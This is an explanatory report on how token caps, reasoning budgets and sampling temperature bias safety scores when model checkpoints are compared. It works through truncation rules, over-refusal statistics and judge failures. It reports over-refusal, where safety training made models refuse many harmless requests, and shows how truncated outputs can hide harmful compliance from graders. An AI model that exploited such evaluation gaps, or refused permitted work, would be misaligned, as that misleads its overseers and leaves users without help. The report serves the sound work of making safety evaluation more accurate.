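# Reasoning budgets, truncated outputs and sampling variance in comparisons of model safety

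## How a safety score is produced and which settings it depends on

A safety evaluation of a language model measures how often the model gives harmful help when someone asks for it. The evaluator sends the model a fixed set of requests, labels each output and averages the labels into a score. AI companies publish these scores when they release a model. Researchers also compare a model's scores before and after further training to find out whether the training made it safer or less safe.

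A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The evaluator decides how many tokens the model may write, how much it may reason before answering, and how random the choice of each token is. These settings affect the score, sometimes more for one version of the model than for another, so part of the difference between scores before and after training may come from the settings rather than from what the model learned.

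### From a request to a label

A safety evaluation might include a request for help breaking into a neighbour's email account. The evaluation software puts the request into the model's chat format and passes it to the model. A reasoning model first writes a reasoning trace, in which it might restate the request, consider the possible purposes behind it and sketch a reply. A special marker ends the trace, and the final answer follows. A judge, which can be a person, another language model or a simple rule, then labels the output.

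In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) applied this procedure to four open-weight reasoning models (models whose weights anyone can download). They split each output at the marker, set the trace aside and passed only the final answer to four classifiers, each of which labelled it as refusal or compliance. When they needed a single label, they counted an answer as a refusal only if at least three classifiers agreed. A trace can therefore contain usable harmful detail without lowering the safety score, as long as the final answer is a refusal. By contrast, the safety reward that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built to train its R1 model covered the reasoning as well as the answer, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

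Judges can be much cruder and only search for set phrases. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) counts an output as a refusal if its first 400 characters contain any phrase from a list that includes "I cannot" and "I'm sorry". That is workable for a model that answers immediately. If someone ran this judge on a reasoning model without removing the trace, the first 400 characters would usually contain only reasoning, and the judge would not check the answer.

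A response can also refuse a request and still be harmful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a case in which the model declined to name a drug dose for injection but then explained in detail how to inject more safely. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading flagged many such responses for their procedural detail, even when they discouraged drug use. A judge that looks only for refusals could well have passed them.

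### The violation rate and the over-refusal rate

The *violation rate* is the share of outputs to harmful requests that the judge labels harmful. If there are *n* prompts and the model answers each of them *k* times, then

$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} y_{ij}$$

where $y_{ij}$ is 1 if the judge labels the *j*-th output to prompt *i* harmful and 0 if not. Names vary. Anthropic reports the complement, a "harmless response rate", which was 94.67% for Claude Fable 5.1 without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product puts before the user's message). That makes a violation rate of 5.33%. With the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer app the same weights came to 0.47%. Ri and colleagues use the term "attack success rate" for the rate at which a model complies with harmful prompts.

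A safety score is hard to interpret without knowing which prompts were used. In one study, using the same judges throughout, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B complied with about 4% of the prompts in one widely used set of harmful prompts and about 45% of those in another, harder set.

A model that refuses everything has a violation rate of zero but is useless, so evaluators also measure the *over-refusal rate*, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. These requests have to involve sensitive subjects or alarming words, because otherwise hardly any model would refuse them. Results from Ri and colleagues show that either rate alone can mislead. When they applied a safety training method called ThinkSafe to Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, the attack success rate fell from 86.9% to 30.9%, but the over-refusal rate rose from 6.0% to 44.6%. Another method, STAR-1, had the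 opposite effect on GPT-OSS-20B, lowering over-refusal from 44.9% to 14.8% and raising attack success from 26.5% to 71.7%. Both methods seem mostly to have changed how readily the model refuses in general, with no clear gain in telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

### The token cap

The *token cap* is the maximum number of tokens the model may generate. Generation stops when the output reaches the cap, even in the middle of a sentence. This is called *truncation*, and the *truncation rate* is the share of outputs that are truncated.

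A reasoning model's trace and answer usually share one token cap. OpenAI warns in its guide to reasoning models that a model may spend anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens on reasoning, and that a response can come back with the status "incomplete" before any visible text appears. It suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) capped Qwen3-8B at 256 tokens on school mathematics problems with reasoning switched on. The reasoning used all 256 tokens, and the average answer length was zero. In a safety evaluation, a missing answer can count as good or bad behaviour, depending on the scoring rule.

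Some evaluators set a separate token limit for the answer. Ri and colleagues let the reasoning trace run up to 16,384 tokens. If it had not ended by then, they inserted the closing marker and gave the model up to 1,024 more tokens to answer, so that every prompt produced something to judge. At most 0.88% of the outputs from their unmodified models needed this.

### The reasoning budget and the effort setting

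The limit of 16,384 tokens is a *reasoning budget*, which applies only to the reasoning trace and not to the whole output. Commercial providers have offered a looser version. In Anthropic's developer guide *Extended thinking*, the budget is a target of at least 1,024 tokens, normally below the output cap, and the model may use far fewer tokens than the target. Newer Claude models no longer accept a budget.

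They instead take a *reasoning effort setting*, which has levels such as low, medium and high and influences how long the model reasons without fixing the number of tokens. OpenAI's levels run from "none" to "max", although not every model supports every level. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes effort as soft guidance, used alongside a cap that the model never exceeds. At low effort, a Claude model may skip reasoning on a simple request. At high effort and above, it is more likely to reach the cap, so an evaluator who raises the effort without raising the cap may get more truncated outputs as well as more reasoning.

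Someone who leaves the effort setting empty for two models may be comparing different amounts of reasoning without knowing it, because defaults vary by model. Most Claude models default to high effort, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 default to medium, and OpenAI's defaults also differ between models. Rows in the same published table can also reflect different reasoning settings. Anthropic pools results with reasoning on and off for models that let users switch it, but reports only results with reasoning on for models that always reason, such as Claude Fable 5.1.

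### The sampling temperature

At each step the model assigns a number, called a logit, to every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the logits into probabilities and draws the next token at random according to them. The conversion is the softmax formula:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token *i* and *T* is the *temperature*. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the tokens with the highest logits, while a high one spreads it more evenly. As *T* approaches zero, the model always picks the token with the highest logit.

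Suppose that an answer to a harmful request can open with only three tokens, with the logits below. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Opening token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| "That" | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| "Sure" | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% |

Halving the temperature makes the compliant opening less than a fifth as likely, even though the model's weights are the same in both columns. Many evaluators also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their probabilities reach a set total, such as 95%. In the example, that filter would keep "Sure" at a temperature of 1 and remove it at 0.5.

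Ri and colleagues used each developer's recommended defaults, with temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0. This is reasonable if the aim is to test each model as people ordinarily run it, but it means that the four models were not all sampled under the same conditions.

The reasoning trace is also sampled, so it can differ between runs of the same prompt. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that fixing one particular trace greatly reduced the variation in whether the model then refused. Much of the randomness in a label therefore seems to come from which trace the model wrote, and one output per prompt is only one sample of the many possible outputs.

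### Checkpoints and reinforcement learning for capability

A *checkpoint* is a saved version of a model's weights at some point in training. Anthropic calls its checkpoints "snapshots". This report mostly concerns comparisons between a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning for capability and one from after it.

Reinforcement learning for capability rewards a model for success at tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and programming. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lays it out, the model generates a line of reasoning, a verifier scores the result, and an update to the weights makes successful lines of reasoning more likely. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early and well-documented case from 2025, shows the arithmetic. For each question the model wrote 16 outputs. Each output earned a reward *r* for a correct final answer, plus one for keeping to the required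 format, and the training algorithm turned the rewards into an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If 4 of the 16 outputs are correct (again an illustration, ignoring the format reward), each correct output gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update then makes the correct outputs more likely and the wrong ones less likely. This reward doesn't measure harm or length. Side effects are harder to study in the released R1 model because DeepSeek added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness in a later stage. A comparison that spans that stage mixes capability training with safety training.

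R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training when their length was left free. Partway through, DeepSeek doubled the token cap used in training from 32,768 to 65,536, and both length and performance jumped at that step. *Re²* (2026) reports the same steady growth under a standard training method and attributes it to more self-reflection, error correction and switching between strategies. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) found that responses lengthened even on problems the model could already solve before training. It suggests that practice on hard problems makes reasoning words more common everywhere, and that each such word tends to start another stretch of reasoning. If that is right, we would expect longer traces on harmful requests too, but these experiments used problems with checkable answers, so they do not settle the question.

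Responses often get longer during training, but not always. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the median response of two models got shorter during reinforcement learning on programming tasks, possibly because shorter responses were more likely to reach a complete answer within the token limit. Developers can also train models to respond more briefly. The training method in *Leash* (2025) penalizes length, and it reduced average responses on competition mathematics from 16,900 tokens to 6,200. Evaluators therefore have to measure whether responses got longer or shorter between each pair of checkpoints.

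### Identical settings, different effects

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator sends 200 harmful requests to each of two checkpoints under the same cap of 4,096 tokens. The earlier checkpoint typically reasons for 800 tokens and the later one for 3,000. The cap might then truncate 2 outputs from the earlier checkpoint and 60 from the later one. The same setting would barely affect the earlier checkpoint but cut off nearly a third of the later one's outputs, and no judge could determine what the missing answers would have been.

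Other settings also complicate the comparison. A reasoning budget of 2,000 tokens would interrupt the later checkpoint most of the time and the earlier one rarely. A "medium" effort setting doesn't specify a length, so training can change how many tokens the model produces under it. If the evaluator removes every limit, both checkpoints reason to their natural length, the length they produce when nothing cuts or extends it. The later checkpoint then uses more computation per request, and people disagree about whether that is a fair comparison.

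Two models sampled at the same temperature can still differ in how random their outputs are. In the softmax formula, doubling every logit has the same effect as halving the temperature *T*. If training doubled the gaps between a model's logits, the later checkpoint at a temperature of 1 would sample just as the earlier one does at 0.5. An evaluator who set both to 1 would therefore be sampling the later checkpoint less randomly.

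Researchers usually make such a comparison to learn about the model's disposition, meaning how readily it helps or refuses across repeated samples when it can finish its output under conditions like those of actual use. Longer reasoning complicates this because the length is itself a result of training. If the later checkpoint refuses more often because it reasons for longer, and its users will let it reason that long, then training did change what those users get. If the violation rate fell only because the cap removed some answers, the model may be just as willing to help with the email account as before. Both cases can produce the same pair of scores, so a difference between the scores does not by itself show that the model's disposition changed.

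## What happens to the score when an output hits the token limit

When the token cap cuts off an output, the evaluator still has to label it, and that label goes into the average. If the cap cuts off more outputs from one checkpoint than from the other, the rule for labelling unfinished outputs shifts the two scores by different amounts.

Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026) explain in *GVS5H*, a study of AI programming, that the server enforces the token limit but the limit never appears in the prompt, so the model gets no warning and no chance to wrap up.

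### Where the cut can fall

A model that reaches the token limit during its reasoning trace returns no answer, and one that reaches it while answering returns only part of the answer. An example response in OpenAI's *Reasoning models* contains 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning. A cap of 1,000 would have ended that output before the answer began, while a cap of 1,100 would have given the user the first 76 of the answer's 162 tokens.

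*Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) calls the first case "reasoning-trace overflow" and detects it by looking for the marker that closes the trace. An output that reaches the limit of about 32,000 tokens without that marker has no answer to grade.

A partial answer is harder to deal with, because the judge has something to read. A compliant answer to the request for help breaking into a neighbour's email account might open with a paragraph about the law and then list the steps. If the output is cut off after the first paragraph, the judge sees nothing harmful. A refusal that loses its last sentence is still a refusal, so cuts inside the answer probably hide compliance more often than refusals.

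Grading instructions also differ on how to treat fragments. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, told their judge to count even partial help towards a harmful goal as unsafe. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a set of harmful requests with its own grading method, ruled that vague or very short instances do not count. The first two steps of a ten-step plan could therefore be graded unsafe under the first rule but not the second.

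A language model acting as judge can also run out of tokens, because its verdict is generated text. Wang and colleagues asked their judge to summarize the request and the response in two or three sentences and then give its verdict on the last line. A cut before that line removes the verdict, even if the tested model finished its answer. When Wang and colleagues tested newly generated prompts, they did not count judgements they could not parse. A cruder program that looks for the word "unsafe" and treats everything else as safe would have labelled the same truncated judgement safe. The risk is greater with a judge that reasons first, since its reasoning counts toward the same token limit.

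### From an unfinished output to a label

When a response runs out of tokens, OpenAI marks it "incomplete" and gives the reason as "max_output_tokens". OpenAI's sample code then checks whether the response contains any text. If so, it prints the text as partial output; otherwise, it prints that the tokens ran out during reasoning. Programs for running open-weight models usually report a finish reason instead, which is "length" if the output hit the cap and "stop" if the model ended it. Evaluators can also read an open-weight model's unfinished reasoning trace. OpenAI hides the raw reasoning from outside evaluators and offers at most a summary of it, along with the number of tokens it used.

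These flags sometimes fail. In a 2025 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Empty incomplete_details from GPT-5 with max_output_tokens*, a user posted a response that had stopped at a 200-token cap but was marked as completed. In another thread, *Gpt-5.4 ignores reasoning_effort="none" when max_completion_tokens is used*, a different user complained that a second OpenAI interface returned nothing even when the cut fell inside the answer. If that is right, the two kinds of truncation look identical there. These are individual reports, although a reply in the second thread says OpenAI's engineers were looking into the problem.

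Even a correct flag doesn't help if the evaluation software passes only the text to the grader. An empty output contains no refusal phrases, so the phrase-matching judge described earlier would count it as compliance. Wang and colleagues' instructions classify replies without substance as safe, so a judge following them would probably label an empty output safe. Gao and colleagues scored it as a failure, which makes sense for a programming test. Other software might record an error and drop the prompt from the average.

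Gao and colleagues' software also had a fallback that searched the unfinished reasoning for a solution when the answer was empty. This can recover a program that the model had already worked out. In a safety evaluation, a fallback like this would make the judge grade the reasoning as if it were the answer, including any harmful detail that the final answer would have left out.

Identifying truncated outputs after a run depends on what the evaluator saved. Gao and colleagues logged a finish reason and a token count for every call in their main runs. For some earlier runs, they stored only the extracted code and whether it passed, so no one can tell from those records which failures were truncations. *TAF-MED* (2026), a study of how models respond to people who want to treat themselves, kept the stop reason with every raw response.

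### How far the score moves

Let *t* be the truncation rate, *v* the violation rate among finished outputs, and *s* the average score that the evaluator's rule gives to unfinished ones. The observed violation rate is

$$V_{\text{obs}} = (1-t)\,v + t\,s$$

The value of *s* is 0 if unfinished outputs count as refusals and 1 if they count as failures. If a judge reads and labels each fragment, *s* falls somewhere in between.

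Suppose two checkpoints both have a violation rate of 20% among finished outputs, but the token limit truncates 2% of the earlier checkpoint's outputs and 30% of the later one's. These numbers are invented.

| Rule for unfinished outputs | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as refusals | 19.6% | 14.0% | −5.6 points |
| Count as failures | 21.6% | 44.0% | +22.4 points |

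Although training did not change the model's disposition, it appears to have made the model safer under the first rule and to have more than doubled the violation rate under the second.

Rearranging the formula gives the size of the error:

$$V_{\text{obs}} - v = t\,(s - v)$$

The refusal rule lowers the violation rate by *t* times *v*, so a truncation rate of 30% always removes 30% of the violations. The failure rule raises the violation rate by *t* times (1 − *v*), which is a large error for a model that rarely does harm. If 1% of finished outputs are harmful and 30% of all outputs are truncated, the refusal rule gives a violation rate of 0.7% and the failure rule gives 30.7%. I think the refusal rule is more dangerous in practice, because 0.7% looks like an ordinary good result, while anyone would notice that 30.7% is wrong.

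Truncation can also hide a real change. Suppose training raised the later checkpoint's violation rate among finished outputs from 20% to 28%, with truncation rates still at 2% for the earlier checkpoint and 30% for the later one. Under the refusal rule, the earlier checkpoint scores 0.98 × 20% = 19.6% and the later one scores 0.70 × 28% = 19.6%, so the score does not show the increase.

The refusal rule also inflates the over-refusal rate if the evaluator applies it to harmless requests, because unfinished outputs then count as refusals. If both checkpoints refuse 5% of harmless requests when they finish, and the truncation rates are again 2% and 30%, the over-refusal rate appears to rise from 6.9% to 33.5%. Together with the apparent fall in violations, this makes it look as if the model has become more cautious.

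### Which outputs the cap cuts off

Dropping the unfinished outputs would give 20% for both checkpoints in the first illustration, but only because the example assumes that those outputs would have the same violation rate, *v*, if completed. In practice, finished and unfinished outputs are likely to have different violation rates. A refusal can take two sentences, while a compliant answer may run to pages of instructions, and a reasoning model may reason longest about requests that are hard for it to classify.

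Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a checkpoint would comply with 40 of 200 harmful requests if it could always finish, a true violation rate of 20%. The token limit cuts off 20 of the 40 compliant outputs but only 10 of the 160 refusals. Dropping the unfinished outputs leaves 20 violations among 170 outputs, or 11.8%. Counting them as refusals gives 10% and counting them as violations gives 25%, so all three rules miss the true rate.

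Wang and colleagues measured this in real outputs. Their method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, places models on a common difficulty scale using prompts that a model passes about half the time. To calibrate the prompts, they sampled 40 outputs per prompt from each of nine open-weight models. They then compared the outputs that hit the token limit with those that did not.

On harmful requests, an output passes if the judge labels it safe. The *pass-rate gap* is the pass rate of truncated outputs minus that of finished ones, so a gap of −0.44 means truncated outputs passed 44 percentage points less often. The fourth column below is the truncation rate times the absolute value of the gap. The last column is the truncation rate on harmless requests that sound suspicious.

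| Model | Truncated, harmful requests | Pass-rate gap | Product | Truncated, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22.9% | −0.44 | 0.101 | 0.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14.0% | −0.12 | 0.017 | 0.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 12.0% | −0.26 | 0.031 | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.8% | −0.32 | 0.038 | 0.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 8.6% | −0.22 | 0.019 | 0.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 3.0% | −0.20 | 0.006 | 0.0% |
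| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.2% | −0.26 | 0.006 | 0.0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2.0% | −0.16 | 0.003 | 0.0% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.9% | −0.08 | 0.001 | 0.0% |

The gap is negative for all nine models, meaning that truncated outputs were harmful more often than finished ones. We would expect this if refusals are short. The true gap may be larger, because the judge could label only the text written before the cut, and some fragments it labeled safe might have become harmful later. The last column shows that a pilot test on harmless requests alone would have found almost no truncation.

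Wang and colleagues treat the product as an upper limit on how far truncation can shift a score. They flag any combination of model and test category where the product is 0.04 or above, which is the case for one of 36. They argue that the limit is conservative because a truncated output often already shows whether the full output would pass.

I doubt the product is a true upper limit on the error. By the formula above, it equals the difference between the score over all outputs and the score over finished ones. It limits the error only if the truncated outputs, with a higher token limit, would have passed at a rate between the recorded rates for truncated and finished outputs. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B the product is under 2 points, but 14% of the outputs were incomplete when the judge labelled them. If most of those labels were wrong, the score would be off by far more than 2 points.

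The one flagged combination is Qwen3-30B-A3B on harmful requests. Wang and colleagues trace it to "Zalgo" loops, in which the model endlessly piles accent marks onto its letters. They say such loops are particular to this model and occur under adversarial prompts, so they classify them as a fault of the model rather than the cap. Because their instructions count text without a harmful payload as safe, the large gap presumably means that many of these outputs contained usable harmful detail before the loops began.

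### How large the cap has to be

Researchers knew before reasoning models existed that output length could distort safety scores. Mazeika and colleagues compared 18 methods of attacking language models by their *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that draw out the harmful behaviour. Earlier studies had often computed this rate by searching the output for refusal phrases. Mazeika and colleagues found that, with this method, changing the number of generated tokens could change the rate by up to 30%. Earlier papers had not used a standard number of tokens, so their results were not comparable. One likely reason for the effect is that a longer output is more likely to contain a phrase such as "I cannot".

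Mazeika and colleagues replaced the phrase search with a trained classifier that classifies the output by its content. They also fixed the output length at 512 tokens so that the new measure would stabilize. This length was sensible for the chat models of the time, which started answering at the first token.

A reasoning model can use all 512 tokens that HarmBench allows before it begins to answer, as Qwen3-8B did with its 256 tokens in Verma's test. OpenAI suggests reserving 25,000 tokens, almost fifty times the HarmBench limit. The HarmBench criteria make the problem worse because text that only analyses or discusses a harmful behaviour does not count as a successful attack, and an unfinished trace usually contains only that kind of text. A reasoning model limited to 512 tokens could therefore get an attack success rate near zero without refusing anything.

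Wang and colleagues tested Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a reasoning model that Microsoft made by further training its earlier model phi-4. One of their tests measures sycophancy, in this case whether a model gives in when a user insists on a false claim. At first, 95.7% of the model's outputs hit the token cap, so the score was based almost entirely on unfinished text. When they raised the cap to 24,287 tokens, the rate fell to 8.1%. Across all the additional models they tested, the number of flagged combinations fell from eight to three out of twenty, but they also corrected one of their judges in the same round, so the higher cap may not explain the whole drop.

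Since one of the two Phi models comes from the other, they make a real example of a comparison before and after training. These are their truncation rates after Wang and colleagues had raised the cap for the reasoning model:

| Test | phi-4 | Phi-4-reasoning-plus |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.0% | 11.6% |
| Answering harmless requests | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Following detailed instructions | 0.2% | 48.5% |
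| Resisting sycophancy | 0.0% | 8.1% |

The reasoning model had a higher token limit but still had more outputs truncated in every test. In the instruction test, its truncated outputs had a pass rate 45 percentage points lower than its finished ones. Wang and colleagues accept that the token limit lowered that score and plan to repeat the test with a higher limit.

Raising the cap helps only to a limited extent. Gao and colleagues ran the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B on 100 hard programming problems, five times each. At a cap of 128,000 tokens, 150 of the 500 runs hit the limit. At 250,000 tokens, 124 still did, and the share of problems solved rose only from 66.8% to 70.0%. Eight runs looped until they used up all 250,000 tokens without producing any code, including one in which the model wrote the same short phrase 7,743 times.

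An evaluator can look for such loops automatically. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* takes the last 64 characters of a trace, finds their nearest earlier occurrence, and treats the distance between the two as the possible length of a repeating passage.

When comparing checkpoints, it helps to know which truncated outputs were looping, because the two causes of truncation have different implications. A model that needed another 2,000 tokens would have answered with a higher limit, but a looping model might never have answered, and its users wouldn't have got an answer either. If training made loops more common, that is a real change in the model, but not in its willingness to do harm.

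### Missing answers that look like bad decisions

*MANAGERBENCH* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) puts language models in the role of a manager who must choose between two options. In one set of scenarios, the option that meets the business goal harms people. In a control set, it only damages objects such as furniture. A good model avoids that option in the first set and picks it in the second. Simhi and colleagues count a response without a clear choice as wrong in both sets, on the grounds that a safe option was always available.

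Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was tested twice, once with a limit of 128 reasoning tokens and once without that limit. With the limit, 44.51% of its responses contained no choice, compared with 0.20% without it. Because every missing choice counts as wrong, both of the model's scores were lower with the limit. For the table rows marked "answered only", I made a rough recalculation by dividing each published score by the share of responses that contained a choice.

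| | Bounded reasoning | Unbounded reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No clear choice | 44.51% | 0.20% |
| Avoided harming people, as published | 34.31% | 56.02% |
| Avoided harming people, answered only | about 62% | about 56% |
| Pursued the goal in the control set, as published | 48.42% | 84.58% |
| Pursued the goal in the control set, answered only | about 87% | about 85% |

When the bounded version made a choice, it seems to have done about as well as the unbounded one. The recalculation is rough because Simhi and colleagues give one rate of missing choices for both sets combined, and because the scenarios that the bounded version answered may not be typical. They warn readers to treat the bounded version's results with caution, but they also present the difference between the two versions as a sign that deeper reasoning could help models with ethical dilemmas. Because of the missing answers,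 this comparison gives little support for that idea.

Simhi and colleagues think the bound on reasoning probably caused the missing choices, but a limit on output length may also have contributed. They capped most models at 1,024 output tokens. They exempted the unbounded Gemini but seem to have applied the cap to the bounded version. In their sample response from the bounded version, the model writes a long ethical analysis in its visible answer and chooses only at the end. The sample from the unbounded version opens with the choice. If these samples are typical, the cap would often have stopped the bounded version before it chose.

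The paper's appendix on refusals describes these responses as evasion. Yet a search for explicit refusals, such as "cannot choose", found none from the bounded version. The search covered only a few exact phrases, so it could have missed some refusals, but it gives no reason to think the model was declining to decide.

### Refusals that look like missing answers

An evaluator watching for truncation may wrongly assume that every empty output hit the token limit. Gao and colleagues counted empty outputs and outputs that hit the limit separately. The table covers 500 runs per model, with a limit of 128,000 tokens and one call per problem.

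| Model | Hit the cap | Contained no code | Of those, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 11 | 10 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 51 | 20 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 150 | 35 | 0 |

Six of Claude Fable 5's nine empty outputs had the stop reason "refusal", so the token limit can explain at most the other three. By contrast, at least 115 of the 150 Qwen3.8-27B runs that hit the limit contained code, often a complete solution, because the model had reached an answer and then kept rechecking it until the tokens ran out. An evaluator therefore needs both the text and the stop reason to identify which answers are really missing.

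Gao and colleagues scored refusals as failures, which lowered Claude Fable 5's score by at most 1.2 percentage points. Confusing refusals with truncation could matter much more in a safety evaluation, because refusals are part of what the evaluator wants to measure. Suppose a model gives 20 harmful outputs and 180 refusals, and 40 of the refusals are empty outputs with a refusal flag. The violation rate is 10%, but an evaluator who mistakes those 40 for truncated outputs and drops them gets 20 out of 160, or 12.5%. If a later checkpoint refused just as often but returned more of its refusals as empty outputs, this evaluator would measure a higher violation rate.

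A content filter can also end an output early, and OpenAI's sample code checks for that separately from the token cap. The model may have been complying until the filter stopped the output. It is reasonable to count such an output as blocked when measuring what users receive, but it may be evidence of compliance when comparing two checkpoints' dispositions.

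## How unfinished outputs should be scored

After identifying the truncated outputs, an evaluator still has to decide how to score them. Suppose the later checkpoint from the earlier illustration produced 1,000 outputs to harmful requests, of which 140 were finished and harmful, 560 were finished and safe, and 300 hit the token cap. (All the worked examples in this section use invented numbers.) The violation rate is 14% if the evaluator counts the truncated outputs as safe, 20% if the evaluator drops them, and 44% if the evaluator counts them as harmful. All three figures are calculated correctly, but they measure different things, so it is misleading to report one as if it were another.

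### Counting unfinished outputs as safe

If a company will run the model under the same cap as the evaluation and wants to know how often its users will receive harmful help, it makes sense to score each output exactly as the user would receive it. An empty reply then counts as harmless because it gives the user no help. A truncated answer that already lists six steps for breaking into an email account is judged on those steps, because the user received them.

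The condition about the cap often isn't met. Evaluators may choose a cap to save money, while users can ask the model to continue, try again or, with an open-weight model, set any cap they like. The rule is also seriously flawed for comparing dispositions, because a checkpoint's score can improve just because it reasons for longer before complying.

### Counting them as failures

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, asked ten models whether a contract supports, contradicts or doesn't mention each of 17 statements. For two of the models, reasoning and answers together were limited to 32,768 tokens. If a model reached its limit before giving its answers, Zhang and colleagues scored the response as wrong rather than excluding it. They call such responses failures of the evaluated configuration, meaning the model together with its settings. This rule is justified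 because a lawyer needs an answer and doesn't get one, even if the model was about to give the right one. It also prevents a model from raising its score by leaving hard cases unanswered.

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tests reasoning in which new information can overturn earlier conclusions. It follows the same rule, on the grounds that giving a valid answer is part of the task.

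This argument also applies to harmless requests in a safety evaluation. Someone who asks a harmless question and gets nothing back is no better off than after a refusal, although the evaluator should record "unanswered" and not "refused". The argument doesn't apply to harmful requests, where counting an unfinished output as a failure would mean counting it as harmful help. An evaluator can instead measure how often the model gives a finished, safe answer to a harmful request. In the illustration, the earlier checkpoint does so 78.4% of the time and the later one 56%. These rates show a real difference in what users get under this cap, without counting unfinished outputs as harmful when they may not be.

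### Giving them a category of their own

The evaluator can also report all three shares (14% harmful, 56% safe and 30% unfinished), so that readers can apply whichever rule suits their question. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues requested the same judgement twelve times for each of 30 contracts. They sorted the contracts into four groups: all answers correct, the same wrong answer every time, valid answers that changed, and at least one invalid response. The last group contained three contracts for the smaller Qwen model and none for seven of the ten models. An average over all responses would have mixed the invalid responses with ordinary mistakes.

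One extra category may not be enough because, as the counts from Gao and colleagues showed, hitting the cap and lacking an answer are different events, and either can be much more common than the other. When Deveci and colleagues switched reasoning on, the very small model Qwen3.5-0.8B hit the cap in 99.2% of outputs but lacked an answer in only 67.6%, while Gemma 4 E2B hit the cap in 0.1% and lacked an answer in 20.9%. In a safety evaluation, if a model refuses and then rambles until the tokens run out, the output still contains its decision, unlike an output cut off during reasoning.

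The weakness of a separate category is that people want to know which checkpoint is safer and can't tell from three shares. Many will probably just compare the harmful shares, 19.6% and 14%, which implicitly counts the unfinished outputs as safe.

### Dropping them

Dropping unfinished outputs is right only if truncation is unrelated to the outcome, as it would be if a server fault had destroyed outputs at random. Truncation by a token cap is rarely unrelated to the outcome. In all nine models that Wang, Yu and Zhang tested, truncated outputs were harmful more often than finished ones.

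A more careful version drops a prompt for both checkpoints whenever either hit the cap, so both are compared on the same prompts. Deveci and colleagues did this for Qwen3.5-4B before and after reinforcement learning on their tasks. Their training gave no reward for an answer that reached 40,960 tokens, and afterwards the truncation rate on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 6.6% to 1.5%. Accuracy rose by 5.4 points on all the questions but by only 1.9 points on those that both versions finished, and the uncertainty interval around the 1.9 includes zero.

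The 1.9-point figure is not a reliable measure of the true gain, because the excluded questions are probably among the hardest and training may have helped with those as well. The two numbers do show that much of the improvement came from finishing more often. The same change could make a checkpoint look worse in a safety evaluation. If training teaches a model to finish, fewer of its compliant answers will be lost to truncation, and the violation rate can rise even though the model has not become more willing to help with harmful requests.

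Deveci and colleagues also scored each model on only the outputs that contained an answer, but they treat this score as a diagnostic, not as the result. Leaving out the outputs without an answer raises the score of Qwen3.5-2B with reasoning on from 1.0% to 3.6%, but hardly changes the scores of most other models. This seems the right way to use the second score, because a large gap between the two is a sign that missing answers matter, though it isn't enough to tell which score is closer to the truth.

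### Raising the cap

All the rules so far score outputs without the missing answers. Obtaining those answers is better if the evaluator has the resources. Verma shows how much this can matter by running Qwen3-8B on 1,319 school mathematics problems under seven different caps, changing nothing else. Reasoning mode was off, and the model always output its most likely next token.

| Token cap | Truncated | Accuracy |
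|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0% | 0.08% |
| 16 | 100.0% | 1.36% |
| 64 | 100.0% | 2.27% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

With a cap of 256 tokens, the model appears to solve about half of these problems. Doubling the cap adds 40 points, but doubling it again adds just over one, because hardly any answers are still missing at 512 tokens.

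These results, like those from *ArgGYM*, show the mechanism but not how large the effect would be in a safety evaluation. A missing answer to a mathematics problem usually counts as wrong, whereas a missing answer to a harmful request often counts as safe, so a low cap makes a model look worse at mathematics but better on safety. The size of the error depends on what the missing answers would have contained, which can't be inferred from mathematics scores.

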